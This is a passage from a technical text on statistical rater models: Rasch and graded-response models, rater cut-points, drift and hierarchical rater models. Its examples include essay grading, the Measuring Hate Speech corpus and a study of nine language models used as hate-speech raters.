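But the model doesn't require the thresholds to rise. For example, the answers "no", "unsure" and "yes" could have a first threshold of 1 and a second of −1. At the midpoint, "no" and "yes" would each have a probability of 42%, and "unsure" would peak at 16%, so it would never be the most likely answer. Niu and colleagues' safety raters used "unsure" this way.

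Disordered thresholds show that raters tend to skip the middle category, perhaps because its wording is vague or because they cannot tell it apart from its neighbours. The disorder does not prove that raters confused the order of the categories, though people often read it that way. In the example, "unsure" still indicates a higher position than "no" and a lower one than "yes".

The standard remedy is to *collapse* categories by merging neighbouring ones and refitting the model. A five-point scale might become a three-point one. This removes distinctions that raters were not making reliably, but it also discards any information those distinctions carried.

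Collapsing categories is not fully consistent with Rasch theory. In a cumulative model, merging two categories just deletes a cut-point and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In a Rasch model, the log odds of a merged category are no longer a simple sum of θ, δ, ρ and a threshold, so a model that holds exactly for five categories can't hold exactly for four. Defenders of collapsing can answer that disordered thresholds had already shown the five categories to be faulty. Even so, the analyst has changed the scale after seeing the grades, and should check the revised scale on new grades.

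### Testing whether a severity is really constant

The model assumes that a rater is equally severe across all criteria and outputs. To test this, analysts add an interaction term for each pairing of rater and criterion, which should be zero if the assumption holds. They can do the same for groups of outputs, such as by adding a term for each pairing of rater and AI model to see whether a rater is more lenient toward one developer's outputs.

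Eckes tested all 150 pairings of ten raters and 15 questions for departures from the model. Four were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the seven or eight expected by chance, and only one remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On the third question, Rater 4 marked 92 of 196 answers correct when the model predicted about 120. Rater 4's severity was 0.12 overall but 0.90 on this question. Rater 8 was more lenient than predicted on the same question, marking 144 answers correct when the model predicted 125. When two raters depart from the model in opposite directions on one question, its scoring instructions are the obvious thing to check.

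### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

The largest demonstration of these methods on ratings of text is *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), in which 11,143 annotators rated 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The comments are not AI outputs, but the problem is the same because thousands of people each grade a small share of the material.

Kennedy and colleagues recruited the annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Annotators answered ten questions about each comment, most with five options, covering topics such as disrespect, insult, dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Each question serves as a criterion in the Rasch model. A higher θ means a more hateful comment, so a severe annotator is one who is less likely to rate a comment as hateful.

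The design had to link annotators who would otherwise have had no comments in common. Each annotator received 26 comments, 20 new and six from a shared reference set. The researchers assigned each new comment to four annotators and spread every batch across the range from supportive to violent. They confirmed that the result was a single connected network, in which no two annotators or comments were more than six links apart.

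The order of the questions was broadly what the researchers had expected, with difficulties ranging from −2.62 for negative sentiment to 3.11 for calls to genocide. Infit for the ten questions ranged from 0.85 to 1.10. The reliability of the annotators' severities was 0.94, which means that nearly all the variation in the estimates reflects real differences between annotators rather than estimation error.

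The scores only partly matched the levels into which Kennedy and colleagues had sorted the reference comments in advance. Average scores rose from level to level, but hostile comments scored much the same as dehumanising ones, and calls for violence much the same as calls for genocide. The researchers took this as a reason to revise their theory of the levels, as Rasch practice recommends.

The final fit statistics are weaker evidence than they would be for an untouched sample, because the annotators removed included those who didn't fit the model. They fitted the model four times, each time removing more annotators and merging answer options. They dropped the 24% of annotators whose infit was above 1.9 or below 0.37, or who said that fewer than a fifth of their comments were about any identity group. Further checks, including completion time, location and extreme severity, left 7,619 annotators,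 a loss of almost a third overall. Many of those removed were surely clicking at random, but removing annotators who don't fit a model will improve its fit regardless. It is also odd to exclude people for extreme severity when the model is meant to correct for severity.

Kennedy and colleagues argue that annotators with different severities *should* give different answers, as long as each is consistent. They propose estimating and removing severity as a check on quality, in place of agreement statistics. This makes sense if annotators differ only in severity. If they also disagree about which comments are worse, low agreement is a sign of that disagreement, and it would be a mistake to ignore it.

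### Nine language models on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol used the corpus to study language models as raters. They gave nine models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, the same ten questions about the same kind of comments. For most analyses, they fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from humans, so that these could serve as a reference for the models. They then estimated only the models' severities and the thresholds.

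All nine language models were less severe than the median human, so they rated text as hateful more readily. GPT-5.4 had a severity of −0.18, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from the same developer, had a severity of −0.76. That difference makes GPT-OSS's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring categories about 1.8 times GPT-5.4's. Across a wider set of 33 models, those with higher scores on a general capability index tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52).

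A single severity did not describe the models well, though. Of the 90 pairings of model and question, 30 had a significant interaction, and a joint test firmly rejected the hypothesis that all the interactions were zero. Every model was more likely to label a comment hate speech than its overall severity implied, and the models were generally less likely to label one dehumanising, violent or genocidal. One comment abusively told an immigrant to learn the language, and 65% of humans but only two of the nine models labelled it dehumanising. Humans and models agreed that another comment, about violence against disabled people, was violent, but 75% of humans and only one model labelled it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol suspect that the models read the extreme questions literally and, because of safety training, apply the hate speech label broadly.

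They also fitted a scale to the language models' answers alone, using 5,990 comments. This scale ranked the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (a rank correlation of 0.92). The thresholds were in order for sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack, and mostly in order for insult and status. For dehumanisation, violence and genocide they followed no overall order, even though the models agreed closely about violence. The agreement figures come from a separate set of 70 reference comments, so the comparison is not exact, but the same pattern of answers could explain both findings. If nearly every model answers a question about violence with one of the two extremes, skipping the middle categories will both raise the models' agreement and put the thresholds out of order.

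The human answers had a similar problem. In the version of the human scale that Sachdeva and Boudol used, the violence and genocide questions have only two of their five categories left.

Severity also depended on the order of the questions. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed it, so that genocide came first and sentiment last, most models became more severe. The change was significant only for the four models with the lowest capability scores (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5). The reversal divided their odds of choosing the more hateful category by between 1.31 and 1.84. The largest shift, for GPT-OSS, was 0.61 logits, slightly more than the gap in severity between GPT-OSS and GPT-5.4 under the original order. Correcting a language model's ratings under one prompt with a severity estimated under another could therefore easily make them less accurate.

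Finally, they tested whether the models' severity depended on whom a comment was about. It did for 82 of 126 pairings of model and group. Relative to their overall severity, all nine models were more likely to find hatefulness in comments about Muslims, and most were less likely to find it in comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable models were generally less likely to find it and the less capable ones more likely.

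These differences are measured against the human scale, so they don't by themselves show that the models are prejudiced. If the human annotators were too lenient about comments on Muslims, those comments' scores would be too low, and an even-handed language model would look oversensitive. The test can detect that humans and models rate comments about a group differently, but it can't determine which ratings are right. It also assumes the human scores are exact, although many of the comments had only about four annotators, so it probably overstates the significance of some differences.

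### When raters differ by more than a shift

The main objection to the Rasch model is that one number per rater is too few. On the scale from 0 to 3, a central rater might have thresholds of −3, 0 and 3 instead of the neutral rater's −1, 0 and 1. For an output at θ = 2, the central rater's expected grade is 2.15 and the neutral rater's is 2.67. For an output at θ = −2, they are 0.85 and 0.33. The central rater is therefore about half a point too harsh on the good output and half a point too lenient on the bad one. Over a balanced set of outputs, the rater's estimated severity would be zero, so the model would correct neither error. A higher ρ would correct the first error and worsen the second, and a lower ρ would do the reverse.

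Raters also differ in how carefully they grade. Because Rasch estimates depend only on total scores, a grade from someone who barely reads the output counts as much as one from someone who checks every claim.

In the Rasch approach, fit statistics identify such raters, and the right response is to retrain them, rewrite the scale or set their grades aside. A model with a slope for each rater would fit better, but it would lose the property that makes Rasch estimates comparable, because the comparison between two outputs would again depend on who made it. The Winsteps manual adds that the model is robust to many forms of misfit, so ordinary irregularities have little influence on the estimates.

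This is a strong reply for people who are building a measuring instrument. They can run a pilot study, find the faulty questions and recruit better raters, and Kennedy and colleagues had enough annotators to lose 3,500. It is much weaker for an evaluator with a finished set of grades from four specialists. Dismissing one of them removes a quarter of the data and perhaps a legitimate point of view. Robustness also depends on the design. A central rater does little damage when 20 people grade each output but a lot when only two do.

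A Rasch model can give each rater separate thresholds and still keep total scores as sufficient statistics for quality, but it then needs many more grades from each rater.

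## Separate cut-points for each rater

A cumulative model describes each rater by the cut-points between their grades. For rater r, c_rk is the cut-point just below grade k:

P(rating ≥ k) = logistic(a_r(θ − c_rk))

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number x into a probability and equals one half when x is zero, as the definition of a cut-point requires. The *discrimination*, a_r, sets how sharply the probability changes as quality moves away from the cut-point. We find the probability of a single grade by subtraction, so the probability of a 4 is P(rating ≥ 4) − P(rating ≥ 5).

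The formula follows if we assume that a rater perceives an output's quality with some random error, then gives the grade whose stretch of the line contains that perceived quality. If the errors follow a logistic curve, which looks much like a bell curve, the expression above is the probability that perceived quality exceeds c_rk. A rater with large errors has a low a_r.

Fumiko Samejima introduced this *graded response model* in 1969 for test questions, each with its own discrimination and cut-points. Later statisticians used the same parameters to describe raters. *On Bayesian Analysis of Multirater Ordinal Data* (Johnson, 1996) applied a Bayesian version to essay grading, with separate cut-points and a separate error size for each rater. A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values for each unknown, and uses the ratings to update it to a *posterior*.

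### From shared cut-points to separate ones

There are two useful models between one set of cut-points shared by all raters and a separate, unconstrained set for each rater. The last column of the table gives the number of parameters to estimate for 15 raters and a seven-point scale.

| Version | Rater r's cut-points | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Common | c_k | 6 |
| Shift | ρ_r + c_k | 20 |
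| Shift and stretch | ρ_r + s_r × c_k | 34 |
| Free | c_rk | 90 |

This version uses common cut-points and has no terms for raters. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes such a model for testing language models, with a latent mean for each prompt and cut-points that all prompts can share. It uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. Because the grades lie on one scale, observing a single 5 also raises the estimated probability of a 4 for that prompt, which helps when there are few ratings.

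A model can give each rater a shift, ρ_r, that represents the rater's severity, as in the Rasch model. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) draws each participant's shift from a normal distribution. The outcome is the difference between a participant's ratings of a language model's answer and a human's answer, from −4 to 4. Subtracting the ratings removes any leniency that applies equally to both answers, so the shift measures how much a participant favours AI answers in general.

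Besides a shift, a model can give each rater a second number, s_r, that spreads their cut-points out or squeezes them together. Rossi, Gilula and Allenby (2001), in *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity*, developed a model with individual location and scale effects for consumer surveys, where some respondents use only the middle of the scale and others only its upper or lower end. They warned that these habits also bias correlations and regressions calculated from the answers. Eckes and Jin took a similar approach to two sets of writing grades, using a Rasch model by Jin and Wang (2018) that has a centrality parameter for each rater. Cao, Stokes and Zhang (2010), in *A Bayesian Approach to Ranking and Rater Evaluation*, describe each rater by bias, discrimination and measurement error.

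Some raters' habits are too irregular to model by shifting and stretching a set of evenly spaced cut-points. In *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, Uto and Ueno (2020) asked one person to give 2s and 4s to more than half of a set of essays. Using a Rasch-type model, they estimated this rater's cut-points as −1.89, −0.20, −0.77 and 2.86. The cut-points on either side of category 2 are 1.69 apart and those around category 4 are 3.63 apart, but the two around category 3 are in reverse order. Shifting and stretching evenly spaced cut-points can't produce that pattern.

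Rasch software can go further and give each rater a separate set of thresholds on each criterion, as Winsteps' *Extended Rater Representations* shows. With 15 raters, four criteria and seven grades, that makes 360 thresholds.

### Two raters and a good output

Suppose rater 1 has cut-points at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and rater 2 has them at −3, −1, 1 and 3. Both have a discrimination of 1. For an output at θ = 2, rater 1's probabilities of passing the four cut-points are logistic(3.5), logistic(2.5), logistic(1.5) and logistic(0.5), which equal 0.97, 0.92, 0.82 and 0.62. Rater 1's average grade is 1 plus their sum, or 4.33. Rater 2's probabilities are 0.99, 0.95, 0.73 and 0.27, which give an average of 3.95.

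By symmetry, a poor output at θ = −2 averages 1.67 from rater 1 and 2.05 from rater 2. Rater 2 therefore looks severe on good outputs and lenient on poor ones. Matching rater 2's averages by only shifting rater 1's cut-points would take a severity of about 0.7 at θ = 2 and about −0.7 at θ = −2, so no single severity fits, as with the central rater in the Rasch model. A stretch of 2 describes rater 2 exactly, so free cut-points aren't needed here.

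The model also changes what we can infer about an output from its grade. If an output has only one grade, its most likely quality is midway between the cut-points on either side of that grade. For a 4, the estimate is θ = 1 if the grade came from rater 1 and θ = 2 if it came from rater 2. For a 3, it is θ = 0 for either rater.

Low discrimination can look like centrality if we compare only averages. Let rater 3 have the same cut-points as rater 1 but a discrimination of 0.5. The table shows how often each rater gives each grade to the output at θ = 2.

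| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 2.9% | 4.7% | 10.7% | 19.5% | 62.2% | 4.33 |
| Rater 2 (central) | 0.7% | 4.1% | 22.2% | 46.2% | 26.9% | 3.95 |
| Rater 3 (low discrimination) | 14.8% | 7.5% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 56.2% | 3.87 |

Raters 2 and 3 have similar averages, but rater 2 gives mostly 4s, while rater 3 gives mostly 5s and a surprising number of 1s. The model therefore uses more widely spaced cut-points for rater 2 and gives rater 3's grades less influence. Halving a rater's discrimination cuts the information in each grade to very roughly a quarter.

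### Wide spacing means more middle grades

Rater 2's wide cut-points go with frequent use of the middle grades, and this holds in general. The probability of grade k is

P(rating = k) = logistic(a(θ − c_k)) − logistic(a(θ − c_(k+1)))

If we move the upper boundary c_(k+1) up, the second term shrinks and the first stays the same, so grade k becomes more likely at every level of quality. Moving the lower boundary down raises the first term and has the same effect. For an output midway between the two boundaries, the probability of grade k is 2 × logistic(a × gap / 2) − 1. With a discrimination of 1, a gap of 1 gives 24% and a gap of 2 gives 46%. If we plot the probability of grade k against quality, the area under the whole curve equals the gap between the boundaries, for any discrimination.

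The end categories each have a boundary on only one side, so 1s and 5s become rarer as the outer cut-points move outwards. A rater with widely spaced cut-points therefore gives more middle ratings, a pattern called centrality. Narrow spacing has the opposite effect, called extremity.

Rasch thresholds behave the same way. Midway between two neighbouring thresholds, the odds of the category between them against either adjacent category are e^(gap / 2), which grows with the gap. Uto and Ueno also note that a larger gap makes the category between the thresholds more likely.

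When each rater has separate thresholds, a rater who favours the middle categories has widely spaced ones. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, who use such a model, describe this relationship inconsistently. They first write that raters who avoid the high or low categories have more closely spaced thresholds, and that raters who use the full scale have more widely spaced ones. A few lines later, they measure centrality by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds and correctly treat *larger* values as a sign of centrality. The first description probably confuses the spacing of the thresholds with the spread of the grades, which bunch together when the thresholds are far apart. The paper interprets its results correctly, describing Rater 10, who had very large standard deviations for many of the summarising models, as scoring in the middle of the scale.

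The standard deviation of a rater's thresholds is a safe measure of centrality only when the thresholds are in order. Thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 have the same standard deviation when reversed, but they imply very different ratings. For a middling output, a rater with the ordered thresholds gives a 3 about 40% of the time and a 1 or a 5 about 11% of the time, while a rater with the reversed thresholds gives a 3 about 5% of the time and a 1 or a 5 about 77% of the time. When Uto and Ueno told one human rater to give 1s and 5s to more than half the essays, the estimated thresholds came out completely reversed, at 1.68, 0.50, −0.32 and −1.86. An analyst should check the order of the thresholds before reading a large standard deviation as centrality. Cumulative models don't have this problem because their cut-points are always in order.

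### Origin, unit and order

The zero point is arbitrary, as in the Rasch model, and here the unit is too. If we double every quality and cut-point and halve every discrimination, the predictions stay the same. Analysts usually fix both the zero point and the unit by giving latent quality a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

A rater's shift needs a constraint as well, because raising it by 1 and lowering all of that rater's cut-points by 1 would leave the model's predictions unchanged. Uto and Ueno make each rater's cut-points add up to zero, so that severity alone determines the rater's overall position. They also make the writing tasks' difficulties add up to zero and the tasks' discriminations multiply to 1.

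Under these constraints, the estimates can show only whether a rater avoids the end categories more than the other raters do. The cut-points are far apart relative to the spread of the outputs both when every rater avoids those categories and when the raters use the scale normally but the outputs are much alike, so the estimates can't distinguish the two cases.

The cut-points also have to stay in order. If c_r3 fell below c_r2, grade 2 would have a negative probability. A common solution is to put the prior on the lowest cut-point and on the logarithms of the gaps above it, since the gaps are then always positive. Priors also help with grades that a rater never gives. If a rater has given no 5s, maximum likelihood pushes the top cut-point to infinity, and if they have given no 2s, it shrinks the gap between the cut-points on either side of grade 2 to zero. A prior keeps the top cut-point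 finite and the gap open. Rasch thresholds don't have to be in order. Uto and Ueno gave each threshold a normal prior without regard to order, and several of their ordinary raters had thresholds out of sequence.

### Do the extra parameters pay?

Uto and Ueno extend the Rasch model with separate thresholds and a separate discrimination for each rater, and a discrimination for each task. To test their model, they simulated ten raters who graded 30 people on five tasks, using a model in which raters differed only in severity. They then altered the grades of some raters. For inconsistent raters, they replaced half the grades at random. For restricted raters, they picked two categories, one on each side of the rater's average, and moved half the grades into them. The table shows the error in the estimated abilities, in standard deviations of ability, when they altered the grades of 60% of the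 raters.

| Model | Inconsistent raters | Restricted raters | Both habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.179 | 0.152 | 0.211 |
| Raters share thresholds | 0.180 | 0.158 | 0.217 |
| Raters share one discrimination | 0.261 | 0.154 | 0.294 |

Separate discriminations cut the error by about 30% when some raters were inconsistent, but separate thresholds cut it by no more than 4%, even when most raters had a strongly restricted range. One reason may be that each person received 50 grades, so upward and downward errors had plenty of chance to average out. With two or three grades per output, separate thresholds could matter more.

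Uto and Ueno got a different result with real grades. They had 34 university students write four essays each and grade one another's work from 1 to 5. They compared models by *WAIC*, which estimates how well a model will predict new ratings, with a penalty for flexibility; lower values are better. The full model scored 11,385. Using the same thresholds for all students raised the WAIC by 108, while using the same discrimination for all of them raised it by only 16. The students differed more in how they used the categories than in how consistently they graded.

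A model can predict grades better without estimating quality better, so Uto and Ueno also repeatedly drew five grades per student and checked how well the ability estimates from different draws agreed. The correlation was 0.60 for simple averages and 0.65 for the full model. With ten grades, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.77. The gain at five grades is modest, about what one or two more grades per student would have added.

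Even that gain may be slightly overstated. Uto and Ueno estimated the rater parameters from all the grades and then applied them to small draws from the same grades, which favours a flexible model. They also report no results for the ordinary model with one severity per rater, on the grounds that the larger models already contain it. So we know that the full model beats averages and several intermediate models, but not how much of the gain would have come from severity alone.

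A high discrimination does not prove that a rater read the output carefully. In the same study, Uto and Ueno asked three extra raters to grade each essay after reading it for no more than 15 seconds, expecting them to be inconsistent. Their discriminations were 1.16, 1.34 and 1.18, higher than those of most of the students. Someone who skims may still grade quite predictably, perhaps by relying on length or other surface features.

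### Severity at a single boundary

Separate cut-points matter most when a decision depends on one of them. Suppose a developer will release a model only if its answers earn at least a 3 for safety. Another rater has the same cut-points as rater 1, except that the one below grade 3 is 0.3 instead of −0.5. For an output at θ = 0, this rater's average grade is only 0.2 points lower than rater 1's, but the chance that the output gets at least a 3 falls from 62% to 43%.

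*When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings* (American Educational Research Association meeting, 2026) proposes a Rasch model with an interaction between raters and category thresholds, so that a rater can be harsh at one boundary and not at others. In its simulations and an analysis of real data, these differences changed the distribution of scores and who passed. Leaving them out of the model biased the estimates of both overall severity and the thresholds. The model also fitted essay grades better than the standard Rasch model.

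The finding about pass marks follows almost directly from the arithmetic above and is a good reason to examine the pass boundary even when overall severities look similar. The better fit to essay grades is stronger evidence that raters really behave this way, though we can't infer from it how often a correction would change a decision.

### Drift over a session

All of these models assume that raters keep the same habits throughout. But raters may become more discerning after the first few outputs, tire after the first hundred, or mark a mediocre answer harshly because the one before it was excellent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) lets discrimination change smoothly with an output's position in the session and lets each rater's severity depend on the quality of the previous output.

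They fitted the model to ratings from 100 volunteers, who each smelled ten odours and judged how pleasant, warm, familiar and edible they were. Relative to its average, discrimination rose from about 0.86 for the first odour to 1.10 around the eighth or ninth, then dipped to 1.05. The original study had varied the order of the odours, so a warm-up effect is a reasonable explanation. For AI evaluation, this is a reason to start each rater with a few practice outputs whose grades don't count. We can learn little from a session of ten odours about fatigue in someone who rates outputs all day.

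The evidence that the previous odour had an effect was weak. The estimated effect was large for some raters, but even their 95% intervals included zero.

Adding both kinds of drift improved WAIC by only 13.8, while adding two interactions improved it by about 1,500. One interaction lets each rater be more or less severe towards a particular odour on all the criteria, and the other lets an odour score unusually high or low on a particular criterion with every rater. When five examiners graded 30 dental students on 30 criteria, drift improved WAIC by 24 and the interactions by about 1,060, although for these data the researchers had to guess the order of grading from the order of the data file.

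This suggests that most of what a model with separate thresholds and discriminations fails to explain relates to the particular things being rated rather than to raters' general habits. But Mignemi and colleagues added both interactions at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from disagreement between raters. WAIC can also be unreliable for models like this one, where each rater-odour pair has its own parameter, estimated from only four grades.

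### How many ratings does each rater need?

We can use the cumulative model to estimate roughly how precisely a rater's cut-point can be measured. Suppose we already know the quality of every output, quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the rater has a discrimination of 1. Each rating then provides about 0.15 units of information about a cut-point at 1.5, so the standard error of its estimate is about 1 / √(0.15 × n) after n ratings.

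| Ratings by this rater | Standard error of the cut-point | Share of the rater's difference that partial pooling keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.47 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.26 | 79% |
| 500 | 0.12 | 95% |

The last column assumes that this cut-point has a standard deviation of 0.5 across raters, and is explained below. With 30 ratings, the estimate is almost as uncertain as a guess based on what other raters do. In practice we also have to estimate the outputs' quality, so the true errors are larger.

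Uto and Ueno's simulations support similar advice. With five raters and 90 ratings from each, the average error in a threshold was 0.34, and it fell to 0.18 with 500 ratings each. The corresponding errors for severity were 0.09 and 0.08. These conditions were favourable because the researchers drew the true values from the same distributions they used as priors. The estimated top thresholds of the 34 students had a standard deviation of about 0.46, so an error of 0.34 would hide much of the difference between students.

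Ninety ratings can be ample for estimating a rater's severity but too few for estimating a full set of cut-points. With about 100 ratings per rater, an evaluator can probably estimate a shift and a stretch for each one, but free cut-points stable enough to judge an individual rater need several hundred. Some of those ratings also have to be of outputs near the cut-points being estimated, since even 500 ratings of excellent outputs reveal almost nothing about where a rater separates a 1 from a 2.

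Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately for each of 19 sources of summaries, so their 6,312 ratings average only about 22 per rater for each source. A rater's estimated centrality varied from source to source, and they caution that many of these estimates may be noisy because the samples were small.

### The overfitting objection

A model with 90 cut-points can overfit to chance patterns in the ratings. If a rater happens to give no 2s in 30 ratings, a model with free cut-points will treat this as a lasting trait and apply it to everything the rater grades. The correction could then add more error than it removes. Uto and Ueno accept that extra parameters improve the estimates of ability only when the reduction in misfit outweighs the additional estimation error.

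Recent evidence supports the objection when ratings are sparse. Xiao (2026), in *New Publication*, summarises a study with Patz and Wilson of scoring by people and machine-learning systems. When each response had few scores, a partial credit model with fixed thresholds often did better than more complex many-facet models because it had fewer parameters to estimate.

Defenders of separate cut-points answer with partial pooling, which shrinks each rater's cut-points toward the average, just as it shrinks the shifts in a linear mixed model. The estimate keeps a fraction V / (V + SE²) of the rater's apparent difference from the average, where V is the variance between raters and SE is the standard error of that difference. In the table above, a cut-point that appears to be 1.0 higher than average is estimated to be 0.53 higher after 30 ratings and 0.95 higher after 500. If raters hardly differ,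 V is close to zero and the model is nearly the same as one with common cut-points.

Some AI evaluation software already works like this, but for test questions rather than raters. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) presents a package whose cumulative logistic model pools information across questions, so that estimates for questions with few results also draw on results from the others.

This reply is convincing when there are many raters. With only a few, the data contain too little information to estimate V. Mignemi and colleagues say that inference about a population of raters is difficult with a panel of about five, and recommend independent priors instead. An independent prior still pulls estimates towards its centre, but the analyst chooses how strongly. For instance, Uto and Ueno's priors for thresholds have a standard deviation of 1, about twice the spread they found among the students,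 so these priors would pull rather weakly.

Partial pooling therefore suits a crowd of hundreds of people with 50 ratings each, but four specialists with 500 ratings each hardly need it. If the four specialists have only 50 ratings each, free cut-points are risky and there are too few raters to provide much information for pooling. A shift, or at most a shift and a stretch with cautious priors, then seems better.

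Mignemi and colleagues' simulations give some support to larger models. When raters didn't drift, including drift in the model raised the error in the latent estimates by about 5%. When they did drift, leaving it out raised the error by 18%. This result may not carry over to sparse data, because each simulated person had 90 grades, from three raters on 30 criteria.

### Checking the fitted model

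WAIC can be used to compare how well several models predict, but all of them may be poor. A *posterior predictive check* tests a single model against the ratings. The analyst draws a set of parameter values from the posterior, uses them to simulate a grade for every rating in the data, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If the real ratings have a feature that rarely appears in the simulated sets, the model does not capture that feature.

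For example, suppose that raters 1 and 2 each grade 100 middling outputs at θ = 0. A model that gives rater 2 the same cut-points as rater 1 predicts that rater 2 will give a score of 3 about 24 times, and between 16 and 33 times in 95% of simulations. Rater 2 would actually give about 46. This is far outside the simulated range, so the analyst has reason to relax the assumption of shared cut-points. If every rater's counts fell within the simulated range, the analyst would have little reason to add cut-points.

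The choice of feature matters because a model with free cut-points will reproduce each rater's share of 3s almost automatically, having used those counts to place the cut-points. It would pass a check on that share even if its estimates of quality were poor. More generally, these checks test the model on the same ratings used to fit it, so they are easier to pass than a test that predicts ratings set aside beforehand.

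A more revealing check is to count how often one rater in a pair gives an output a 5 and the other gives it a 1 or a 2, and compare this count with the simulations. The model lets each rater's cut-points fall anywhere on the line, but it assumes that all raters share the same underlying order of outputs. If strong disagreements are much more common than the model predicts, and the same raters keep taking the same sides, then separate cut-points can't explain the disagreements, and the raters probably differ about which outputs are better.

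## A true category seen through imperfect raters

The models so far place each output on a continuous line, and raters differ in where they divide it. Another approach assumes that each output has one true category in the rubric and that raters sometimes report the wrong one. Suppose a rubric reserves a 3 for answers with exactly one factual error. A rater who gives such an answer a 4 has probably missed the error, rather than put the boundary between 3 and 4 in a different place.

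### The hierarchical rater model

In *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002) developed a two-level model of this kind for school tests with several markers. At the upper level, an output's latent quality, θ, determines how likely it is to belong in each category on a given criterion. They use a Rasch model for this step, without a severity term because no rater is involved yet. The category in which the output belongs is its *ideal category*, ξ (xi).

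At the lower level, real raters report grades near ξ. The probability that rater r reports grade k is proportional to

exp(−(k − ξ − φ_r)² / (2ψ_r²))

Here φ (phi) is the rater's bias, in points on the rating scale. A severe rater has a negative φ, but a positive ρ in the Rasch model. The rater's inconsistency is ψ (psi), and a larger ψ scatters the grades more widely around ξ + φ.

For example, suppose a rater with φ = −0.6 and ψ = 0.5 grades an output whose ideal category is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The grades centre on 2.4 and 2ψ² is 0.5, so grade k has weight exp(−2(k − 2.4)²). Dividing the weights by their sum, 1.239, gives the probabilities.

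| Reported grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.020 | 0.726 | 0.487 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Probability | 1.6% | 58.6% | 39.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

This rater grades a true 3 as a 2 more often than as a 3. If all five true categories are equally common, an output this rater grades as a 2 has a 58% chance of being a true 3 and a 39% chance of being a true 2.

Patz and colleagues fitted the model to a study of a Florida mathematics test, in which 38 raters marked 557 pupils' answers to 11 questions. All but one of the raters had a bias (φ) between −0.5 and 0.5, so those raters gave the ideal category more often than any other. Their inconsistency (ψ) varied more, from 0.06 to 0.70. The most consistent rater had one of the least certain bias estimates, with a 95% interval from −0.44 to 0.43. When ψ is that small, the rater gives the ideal category almost every time whether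 φ is −0.4 or 0.4, so it's impossible to tell from the grades which value is right.

Unless someone supplies the ideal categories, the model has to infer them from the pooled grades, so they reflect the raters' consensus. Rater 36's inconsistency was 0.05 with two grades per answer and rose to 0.37 when Patz and colleagues added four more grades per answer from other raters, although Rater 36's own grades had not changed. Testing programmes often have experts agree on grades for a set of answers in advance, and Patz and colleagues suggest using raters' performance on those answers to inform the estimates. An AI developer could do the same by having specialists check a few dozen outputs against sources.

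### Can more raters give more precision?

The model's main purpose was to correct an error in how Rasch models combine several ratings of the same answer. A Rasch model treats all the grades as independent once it has accounted for quality, difficulty and severity. But grades of the same answer also share whatever is peculiar to that answer. If an AI model happens to know one obscure fact and ten raters praise the answer, a Rasch model treats their grades like praise for ten separate answers, though they are evidence of only one good answer.

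The arithmetic is simplest with ordinary averages. Suppose an AI model answers ten prompts and R raters grade each answer. The quality of its answers has a variance of 1 across prompts, and rater error adds a variance of 1 to each grade. If we use the average grade to estimate how well the model does on prompts in general, the estimate has a variance of 1/10 + 1/(10R). If we wrongly treated every grade as if it came from a separate answer, we would calculate 2/(10R).

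| Raters per answer | Correct standard error | Standard error if all grades were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

Adding raters can't bring the standard error below 0.32, because there are only ten answers. The same kind of limit applies when we estimate an output's overall quality from its grades on a few criteria. It doesn't apply if we only want to know how good one output is on one criterion, because then we aren't generalising to other outputs or criteria.

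Patz and colleagues measured the effect by simulating 500 pupils who each answered five questions, with three raters grading every answer. For five pupils spread from the lowest ability to the highest, the Rasch model's 95% intervals were 36% to 57% narrower than the hierarchical model's. The Rasch intervals did not contain the true abilities of the lowest and highest pupils, while the hierarchical model's intervals contained the true abilities of all five. Some of the narrowing came from a compressed scale, because inconsistent raters give extreme answers more middling grades and the Rasch model did not correct for this. But the compression was only about 12%, so most of the difference came from treating the grades as independent. Because the simulated data came from the hierarchical model, the result shows how large the error can be when that model is right, but not how large it usually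 is.

The Florida data give a more realistic picture of what extra raters add. For five pupils, the average width of the hierarchical model's intervals was 2.47 with three questions and two grades per answer. Using all 11 questions reduced it to 1.71, but tripling the grades to six per answer only reduced it to 1.69. One pupil's interval widened from 1.26 to 1.50, which Patz and colleagues attribute to disagreement among the added raters. In simulations by Song and colleagues, which also used the hierarchical model to generate the grades, doubling the number of questions cut the error in estimated ability by 25% to 37%, while adding a second rater cut it by roughly 9% to 17%. Evaluators comparing AI models should therefore usually spend extra money on more prompts before paying more people to grade the same answers.

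The hierarchical model also fitted the Florida grades far better than a Rasch model did. Its BIC, a measure of misfit with a penalty for extra parameters, was 35,198, compared with 55,667 for the Rasch model. But the hierarchical model links the grades given to the same answer and also lets raters differ in how consistent they are. The Rasch model does neither, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from linking the grades.

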